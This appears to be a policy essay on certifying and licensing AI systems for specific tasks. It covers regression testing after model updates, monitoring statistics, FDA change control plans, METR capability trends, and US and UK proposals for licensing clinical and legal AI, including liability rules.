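A certifier would benefit from knowing in advance which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict this for five updates of small downloadable models. Of 500 programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and each update broke between 17 and 40 of those. On a general knowledge question, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

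The old model's low confidence didn't fully explain which answers the update broke. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on hard mathematics and code, but no signal worked best for every update. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model. That works only while the old model is available, and most of their signals need access to a model's internals that commercial suppliers don't give. Most deployers can find the broken cases only by running all the cases again.

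### What to do at each change

The deployer should ask the supplier for a dated version of the model that won't change, and record which version handled each case. Some suppliers also offer a name that always points to their latest model. A deployer who uses that name could lose the certified configuration overnight without noticing.

The certifier then needs a retained set of graded cases, which it reruns after every change to the configuration and which nobody working on the system may see. The set should include ordinary cases from each approved task, cases that earlier versions got wrong, planted errors, and some excluded cases to check that the rules and classifiers still stop them. When the output is a decision or a sum of money, a rerun costs less than the original test because people only have to grade the answers that changed, but letters have to be graded again.

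A retained set of cases becomes a less reliable test because staff who adjust the system after each failed run gradually fit it to those cases. The set also omits kinds of claim that have appeared since the certifier collected it. Each renewal therefore also needs fresh cases from the last few months.

The certifier has to compare the two versions case by case. With 600 retained claims and the update described above, about 12 claims would newly fail and 24 would newly succeed. Some of these changes may be due to chance. An unchanged system that fails at random on 5% of cases would appear to break 4.75% of all cases on a second run and fix as many. The certifier should therefore rerun the cases whose results changed several times on both versions, ideally starting before the supplier retires the old one.

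If nine of the 12 new failures persist, and seven of those are claims where the system confused the day and the month, the insurer should go back to having people check every claim of that kind. The system can keep its approval for other tasks if its results on them still support it. By the 3/n rule, the certifier needs about 300 cases of a task with no new failures to show that an update causes new failures in fewer than 1% of that task's cases.

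If the insurer changes only the tool that reads receipts, a per-task certifier can retest that task and the ones that use its output. A new model affects every task, so each needs its full test again. A whole-role certifier might rerun only 600 cases drawn from all the office's work. But if the update caused failures in a tenth of the cases for a task that makes up 4% of the work, that sample would show only two or three more failures, which are easy to dismiss as chance. A reasonable compromise is to screen every task with a small sample and have people check all of the new version's work until the full tests are done.

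The certificate should list in advance the events that suspend it:

- a single failure of the most severe kind, such as sending a customer's papers to a stranger
- too many failures in the monitored sample
- any change to the model, instructions or tools that the certifier hasn't tested
- a sharp change in the share of cases that the system escalates, or in the kinds of case arriving
- a missed round of monitoring

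During a suspension, the insurer can keep using the system if it goes back to checking every output before it reaches a customer. This requires enough employees who still know how to do the work.

### How long a rising failure rate goes unnoticed

Suppose the insurer's system handles 1,000 claims a week and staff check a random 50 of them. The certificate allows a failure rate of 0.5%. One failure in a week's sample isn't alarming, because a system at the limit would produce one in about 22% of weeks. The insurer therefore suspends the certificate if it finds four failures among the 200 claims checked in the last four weeks. A system at the limit would trigger a suspension less than once a year on average, and one that fails 0.2% of the time would almost never trigger one.

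Now the failure rate rises to 2%. With m checks a week and a failure rate of p, finding k failures takes on average:

k / (m × p) weeks

Here that is 4 / (50 × 0.02), or four weeks. The four failures must also fall within the same 200 checks, which raises the average to about four and a half weeks. By then the system has mishandled about 90 claims, compared with 23 if it had stayed at the limit. Checking 100 claims a week would halve the delay.

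Smaller rises take much longer to detect. If the rate only doubles, from 0.5% to 1%, the alarm takes about 16 weeks to go off. It also takes that long after a rise to 2% if the reviewers notice only half of the failures. Reviewing in monthly batches, as in the last phase of Utah's pilot, can delay detection by up to another month.

A retained set can expose a change in the model much sooner. Suppose the insurer reruns 200 claims every night that the system used to get right. If a silent update makes the system fail on 2% of such claims, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 fails on the first night. But the insurer still needs the weekly sample to detect a change in the customers' claims, because the nightly run reuses the same claims.

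### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, since they normally need to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. In December 2022 Congress added a section on predetermined change control plans to the law on medical devices, as the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) recounts. The manufacturer submits a plan of future changes with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

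The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers planned changes to devices that use AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

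In a hypothetical example, the maker of an eye test wants its software to accept photographs from a second make of camera. In its plan, the maker describes the change, explains how it will collect new photographs and keep some out of training, and sets the accuracy that the updated software must reach. If the software falls short, the maker can't lower the target and release it anyway, because a plan covers only changes made exactly as authorised, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the guidance. The maker also can't use the plan to start detecting a different disease, because every change has to stay within the device's intended use.

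The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. This is worth copying. If ten updates each lose 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, each may look acceptable next to the version before it, but the last is 2 points worse than the system the regulator approved.

The plans assume that the manufacturer does the retraining, so they fit general-purpose models poorly. The FDA asks what data the manufacturer will use, which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining. An insurer that rents a model from a supplier can answer none of these questions. Replacing the model with its successor isn't a specific change either, since the successor may perform differently on every task.

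The insurer could still write a plan for the parts it controls, such as new policy documents or a stricter escalation threshold. For a new model, it could agree on the tests and pass marks in advance, but it couldn't describe what will change. Approval would then depend entirely on the tests, so people should check the new model's work for a while even if it passes. The insurer can also negotiate for notice of changes and a few months with both versions available. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers doesn't have to negotiate for these, because the model changes only when the deployer changes it.

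### Reviewing the excluded tasks

The tasks that a certificate excludes also need regular review, because models are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this improvement by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it would grow roughly tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in the 24 months that American hospitals may leave between appraisals of a doctor.

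The estimated pace of improvement seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A year-old exclusion therefore rests on tests of a much weaker model, and the insurer may be paying people for work that the system could now do.

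But none of this shows that any particular weak task has improved. Succeeding half the time is far from failing only 0.5% of the time. A system can also be weak at a task for reasons unrelated to its length. Seeing that a stain is old, for example, takes a claims handler only a minute. METR (2026) also called the trend "somewhat sensitive" to the choice of tasks.

Progress has also been uneven across kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the measures that sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, which makes training easier. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than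 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within software, AI agents' competence varies widely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where coding agents still perform unevenly on the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

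The certifier can check with little effort whether an excluded task has become easier by keeping 20 graded cases for each excluded task and running them on every new model. A system that still fails 20% of the time would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time, so a perfect score justifies the full 600-case test. It should never lead straight to approval, though, because frequent screening makes a lucky pass more likely. Some licensing proposals call for retesting every year, but at the pace of improvement METR has measured, an exclusion could be out of date well before then.

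## Approving tasks or licensing roles in law

The law reserves much of the work of treating patients and preparing court papers for licensed people. A company therefore has less freedom to give this work to an AI system than an insurer has to let one settle claims. American lawmakers are now working out how an AI system could get permission to do the reserved work. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that more than 280 AI bills affecting health care came before state legislatures in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July.

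A law could approve a product for one use, license the AI system as a practitioner, license the company that runs it, or leave a physician to take responsibility for it.

### Approving a product for an intended use

US law treats much of the software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. The manufacturer states an intended use, such as finding diabetic eye disease in adults, and usually has to give the FDA evidence for that use before selling the product. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under this system, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, 2025).

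Per-task certification suits uneven competence well because a product that reads retinal scans perfectly still needs another approval to read mammograms. But if one product looks for ten conditions on the same scan, the regulator needs a separate result for each condition.

General-purpose models are hard to regulate as medical devices. Penn LDI explains that device rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, whereas a generative AI product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the whole. A chatbot that can discuss any symptom also has no obvious list of intended uses. Its maker can name a few, but patients will ask about others. Some features avoid review altogether. MedTech Dive reported that in 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI that gives users personalised wellness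 advice, and that the company said this required no submission to the FDA.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper asks 26 questions and is not guidance, even in draft, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The agency is considering a competency-based approach that borrows from how clinicians are licensed. It would evaluate the finished product as configured, not the underlying model, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Testing the certified configuration in this way is the right approach.

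### Licensing the system as a practitioner

Bressman, Shachar and Stern, writing with Ateev Mehrotra, would license medical AI much as states license clinicians. By Penn LDI's account, the system would go through these stages:

1. It passes national examinations in a set of predefined competencies.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, a stage the proposal calls a "residency".
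3. The licensing board grants a scope of practice that names the approved functions, the patients they cover and how independently the system may act.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally, monitors the results, and can switch the system off.
5. Every year, the system repeats updated tests of each competence, and the board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board investigates complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand a repair or revoke the licence, and it publishes what it did.

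Ideally a new federal board would run the scheme, with the FDA assessing systems beforehand and state medical boards handling discipline.

The best argument for licensing is that a general-purpose model can do hundreds of clinical jobs, and a separate product application for each would overwhelm everyone involved. A licence can cover many functions and change as evidence comes in. The board also has milder options than a ban. If a system starts missing drug interactions, for example, the board could require supervision only for prescribing.

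Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing clinical AI in *JAMA* in April 2026 and asked Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight to run the scheme. Bergman described to Penn LDI how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. After a supervised period, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined scope in that clinic, perhaps taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone. States would keep control of scope and supervision but would have to accept the federal finding of competence.

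Examinations are the weakest part of both proposals. In a Medscape article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), an expert named McCoy describes the models' "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can do exceedingly well on one test and fail abysmally on another. Comparing a model with the median candidate does little to guard against this, because a model could beat most candidates on its total score while getting every question on one disease wrong.

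Supporters of licensing can reply that the examination admits the system only to supervised practice. The licence then limits it to named functions, each hospital checks it on local patients, and the annual tests cover every competence. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable". He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not hold in another hospital.

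This reply works only if the named functions are narrow. One example function in the Bressman proposal, image interpretation, covers everything from a broken wrist to a faint shadow on a lung. A system could pass its examination and residency in image interpretation and still miss one uncommon fracture every time, because a few hundred supervised cases might not include one. If the functions were as specific as a hospital's list of privileges, the licence would largely meet McCoy's objection, but it would then be a form of per-task certification.

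According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the Bressman proposal would give developers a licence for the base model. But two companies can build very different products on one base model, and changing the instructions can make the model fail a task it had passed. The FDA's paper avoids this problem. The residency and local checks in the Bressman proposal would catch some of this, but licensing each configuration would be safer.

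### Licensing the company as a provider

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would create a new type of health care provider, a company with a state licence to deliver clinical services through AI. Whether a service needs a licence depends on how independently the AI acts and how serious the patient's condition is:

| Patient's condition | AI advises | AI acts, and a clinician can intervene | AI acts alone |
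|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No licence | No licence, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices | Level 3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No licence | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Level 1, with exceptions | Level 2 | Level 3 |

The FDA's discussion paper has a similar grid. According to the law firm Covington (2026), its axes are how far the software directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Both grids are sensible ways to decide how much evidence to demand, but neither measures how often a system fails at a particular task.

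The Cicero Institute argues for the bill by saying that shortages and long waits already harm patients, who will use unregulated consumer apps if nothing else is available. A licensed company would need malpractice insurance, a physician as medical director and the patient's informed consent. It would start with a two-year provisional licence, during which the state could limit the number of patients, the conditions covered or the share of cases handled without a physician's review. To get a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty.

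A company may do anything consistent with its licence level, the standard of care, and the validated specifications and intended use it submitted to the state. A company that validated its AI only for asthma couldn't use it to treat depression, so the bill isn't quite whole-role certification. But the performance benchmark can still be an average over everything the company offers. The state may look at false negatives and results for subgroups, but the bill doesn't require a minimum for each task, so a system could beat doctors overall while missing something almost every doctor would notice.

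The state might also struggle to add such minimums later. Any general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do, or creates a new material barrier to entry, needs a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member board that the governor appoints and can dismiss. Four seats go to licensed clinicians and four to experts in fields such as health technology and AI. Any four members can block a restriction. The state must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which is hard to collect for a task that nobody has tested.

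Three other provisions weaken the bill's safeguards:

- If the state takes more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 if it needs an ethics review), the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements.
- Limits on location and patient numbers don't apply to consenting patients whom a physician certifies as having certain high needs, including severe or multiple chronic conditions. Some of the sickest patients could therefore join before the company has treated many healthier ones.
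- Companies must keep a copy of every version of their system for two years so that auditors can replay its decisions, but this doesn't cover inaccessible parts such as another company's language model. If that company replaces the model, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the error.

Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and the institute posted a revised version, 2.1, on 25 September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, has posted a nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The ALEC text is a member's draft and becomes official policy only if ALEC's task force and board approve it.

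### A federal bill on AI prescribing

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. A state statute must authorise the AI to prescribe "the drug involved", and the FDA must have approved, cleared or authorised the technology (AGORA, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, 2025).

The bill would not by itself authorise any AI to prescribe. A state could permit AI to prescribe a single blood pressure tablet or every drug on the market, so the state's statute would largely decide whether AI was approved for a task or licensed for a role. The bill's worst omission, as Workman (2026) notes in *Automating Licensed Professions*, is that it doesn't specify who is liable if the AI is wrong or how people would stay involved.

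The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Identical bills introduced in 2021 and 2023 failed, according to an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Schweikert (2025). A newer Senate proposal, Senator Cassidy's discussion draft, would have Medicare run a trial of paying for AI that does clinical work independently, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 1 December.

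### Working under a physician

Utah's AI office has shown its medical board four options for permanent law, in slides from the State of Utah:

- AI works in collaboration with a physician who oversees it.
- AI gets a licence like a physician's, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and enforcement by the state's licensing division.
- Companies collect evidence in structured, monitored trials.
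- The state oversees each system throughout its life, watching for harm, bias and declining performance.

A state that chose either of the first two options, licensing AI or letting physicians supervise it, would still need evidence from trials before approval and lifelong oversight afterwards.

Collaboration is probably the easiest option to adopt, because many nurse practitioners already work under collaborative agreements with physicians. A physician could agree in writing that an AI system will renew certain medicines for certain patients, and specify when it has to ask for help. The physician could also withdraw one task the day after a worrying mistake, without waiting for a regulator. The state wouldn't have to define competence for AI systems in general.

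A physician's time limits how much the AI can do. If reviewing a renewal properly takes two minutes, 240 reviews fill an eight-hour day. Physicians will be tempted to sign without looking. Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, and that only AI working with little or no supervision would add enough capacity.

Utah's AI office, working with state representative Dave Shallenberger, posted the state's latest draft law on 24 November 2026 for the legislature's 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft describes three types of clinical AI system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed clinician decides to. A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts before a clinician reviews the case. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose and start treatment without meaningful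 review.

For a review to count as meaningful, a clinician has to judge that particular output for that particular patient before the patient receives it, and must be free to change or reject it. Under the draft, none of these is enough:

- spot checks on some of the cases
- a review that takes place once the patient already has the output
- confirmation merely that the software worked or the paperwork is in order
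- an arrangement in which a clinician's silence counts as approval
- review by a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the case

This is a good definition because it depends on whether the clinician could realistically catch an error. The reviews in the later phases of Doctronic's pilot would not meet it. Under the draft, systems that act before review could not get a permanent licence and could operate only under temporary agreements like those in the pilots. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone".

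### A law firm that can't propose case law

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, its first purely AI-based law firm. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its prices start at £2 for a "polite chaser" letter, according to Legal Cheek.

The SRA's statement on Garfield lists several limits. The system can't propose relevant case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. It takes each step only with the client's approval, and the firm monitored claims more closely after launch. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield also gives no advice on the merits of a case. The SRA's statement presents the restriction on case law as part of how the firm manages hallucinations, but doesn't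 make clear whether the SRA imposed it or the firm designed it in.

Garfield has the same kind of permission as any other authorised firm, but its AI does only a few defined tasks. Chasing debts also suits AI because the facts are often in an invoice and a few emails. But a client without legal training may not notice that a claim form leaves out something important, so client approval is a much better check on whether the client wants to sue than on whether the document is correct.

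This example also shows that a regulator doesn't need a new kind of licence to authorise AI. The SRA licensed a firm with solicitors in it and held them responsible.

### Who pays for testing

The manufacturer of a medical device pays for the evidence. The FDA has suggested that the supplier of a general-purpose model could file confidential information about it, which device makers could cite in their applications, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would spare device makers some repeated work. But the file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes.

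Licensing spreads the cost more widely. Bergman's proposal would require developers to pay fees and hospitals to check the system on their own patients. The Cicero bill also charges companies fees to cover the costs of regulation. Patients would bear some of the cost of errors during the provisional period, because the bill caps their damages for pain and other non-economic harm unless the company was grossly negligent or worse.

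Collaboration may leave testing to the people least able to do it. Suppose a practice wants 600 cases without a failure on each of 20 tasks, to support a failure limit of 0.5% per task. If each case takes ten minutes to grade, grading would take 2,000 hours, about a year of one physician's working time. Few practices would do this, and if a hundred did, they would mostly repeat each other's work.

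Testing would take much less time if the developer ran the large tests once, under independent supervision, and each practice looked only for local problems. A screening sample of 14 cases for each of the 20 tasks would take about 47 hours.

### Who answers for errors outside the scope

A restriction on scope protects patients less if nobody is responsible when the system breaks it. In medical-device law, courts look to a product's intended use to determine what the manufacturer offered it for, and a doctor who uses it for something else usually bears more responsibility. This division of responsibility is harder to apply when a chatbot drifts from an approved subject to an unapproved one mid-conversation, because no doctor chose the new use.

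The Bressman proposal bases liability on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and hospital are liable for restricted licences and higher-risk functions, and developers become liable as the system works more independently. This gives developers a reason to be careful before asking for more independence. But it leaves a gap when a system licensed to work under supervision exceeds its scope without alerting the supervisor, because it seems unfair to blame the clinician for a decision they had no chance to review.

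Under the Cicero bill, the company owes patients the same kind of duty as a human provider. The medical director is protected from automatic liability only while the AI acts within its scope, so the director could also be liable if the AI goes outside it. However, a patient's condition is judged by the information reasonably available at the time, so if a system mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, the later diagnosis doesn't by itself put the company in violation. That is fair if any careful doctor would have made the same mistake, but less so if the AI failed to ask an obvious question. A court would then have to decide whether the company reasonably relied on incomplete information.

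Utah's draft gives patients a clearer route to compensation. If a system acts before any clinician reviews the output, anyone who controls it can face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would. This includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure, limit or disable the system. The patient can recover the full amount from any one of them, so a company can't avoid liability by arguing that another company should have kept the system within its scope. As Nonalgorithmic points out, a hospital that configures such a system might count as a controller, which could make hospitals reluctant to adjust these systems, even to make them safer.

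For assistive systems, the draft presumes that a clinician who relied on a wrong output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient can overturn this presumption by showing that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error. In effect, a jury decides, and jurors may react strongly to what the AI recommended. In a Brown University experiment, also described by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults gave their verdict on a radiologist who had overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the radiologist had worked without AI, 56.3% of them sided with the patient. The share was 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A certificate that states the system's error rates could therefore matter in court as well as in the clinic.

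Health care provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for faults in the model, but only the hospital knows whether it used the system on patients the system wasn't approved to treat. For Garfield, the SRA made named solicitors responsible for all of the system's outputs and anything that goes wrong.

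### How the list of tasks grows

A device maker that wants to add a new use normally has to apply again, because a predetermined change control plan can't take the device beyond its intended use. Applying again is slow, but the company has to produce evidence before patients are exposed to the new task. Under the Bressman proposal, the licensing board would widen the system's scope, presumably after new tests and more supervised work.

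By contrast, the Cicero bill treats AI services within its scope as "presumed authorized unless a specific, data-backed safety risk is identified". The requirement for validated specifications limits this presumption, and a provisional licensee needs performance data to move from supervised to independent work. But in a dispute over a borderline task, a lack of data favors the company. When a system's competence is uneven, a lack of data should count against the company instead.

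Garfield's founders built the system in modules so that they can add more later, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The first authorisation took eight months, and the SRA is monitoring the firm. If a new module drafted defences as well as claims, it would be sensible to test it separately and restore the closer checks Garfield had at launch.

Regulators could combine a broad licence with narrow permissions, as they do in aviation. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, notes that pilots have a general certificate plus a type rating for particular aircraft, and proposes narrower credentials for specific kinds of work done with AI. A medical AI company could get a general licence by showing that it has insurance, keeps records and reports errors, then add tasks one at a time by providing new performance evidence for each. The regulator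 wouldn't have to inspect the whole company again for each new task.

### Who could use the rules against competitors

Physicians have an interest in keeping AI's role narrow. In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) told its leaders to push for laws under which AI works at the direction of the treating physician, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). A resolution submitted to the AMA went further, asking for model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

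The AMA's more recent proposals are easier to defend. Its October framework would let AI perform clinical functions if evidence supports their use and performance stays good. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework addresses which tasks an AI agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. A footnote defines licensure as permission for "a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". Limiting licensure this way would benefit doctors, but it also suits systems with uneven competence.

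AI companies can also use the rules to their advantage. The Cicero Institute, whose founder Joe Lonsdale also co-founded the data company Palantir, describes the two-thirds vote in its bill as protection against "professional turf wars". The bill would also bar every other licensing board from restricting the use of licensed AI services. This would stop a medical board from restricting them to protect its members' incomes, but also from acting on a real danger that its members had noticed first.

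Strict testing could also benefit established developers. Large companies can afford high fees and a long supervised period more easily than small companies can. Under the FDA's idea of confidential model files, a supplier that sells its own medical product might decline to file one that its rivals could cite. A regulator could reduce these advantages by basing fees on company size and letting small developers use a shared, secret set of test cases.

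The Cicero bill rightly requires a restriction to rest on evidence of harm and be no broader than necessary, but the same standard should apply to expansions. If removing a task from AI requires six votes and substantial evidence, adding one should require at least as much.
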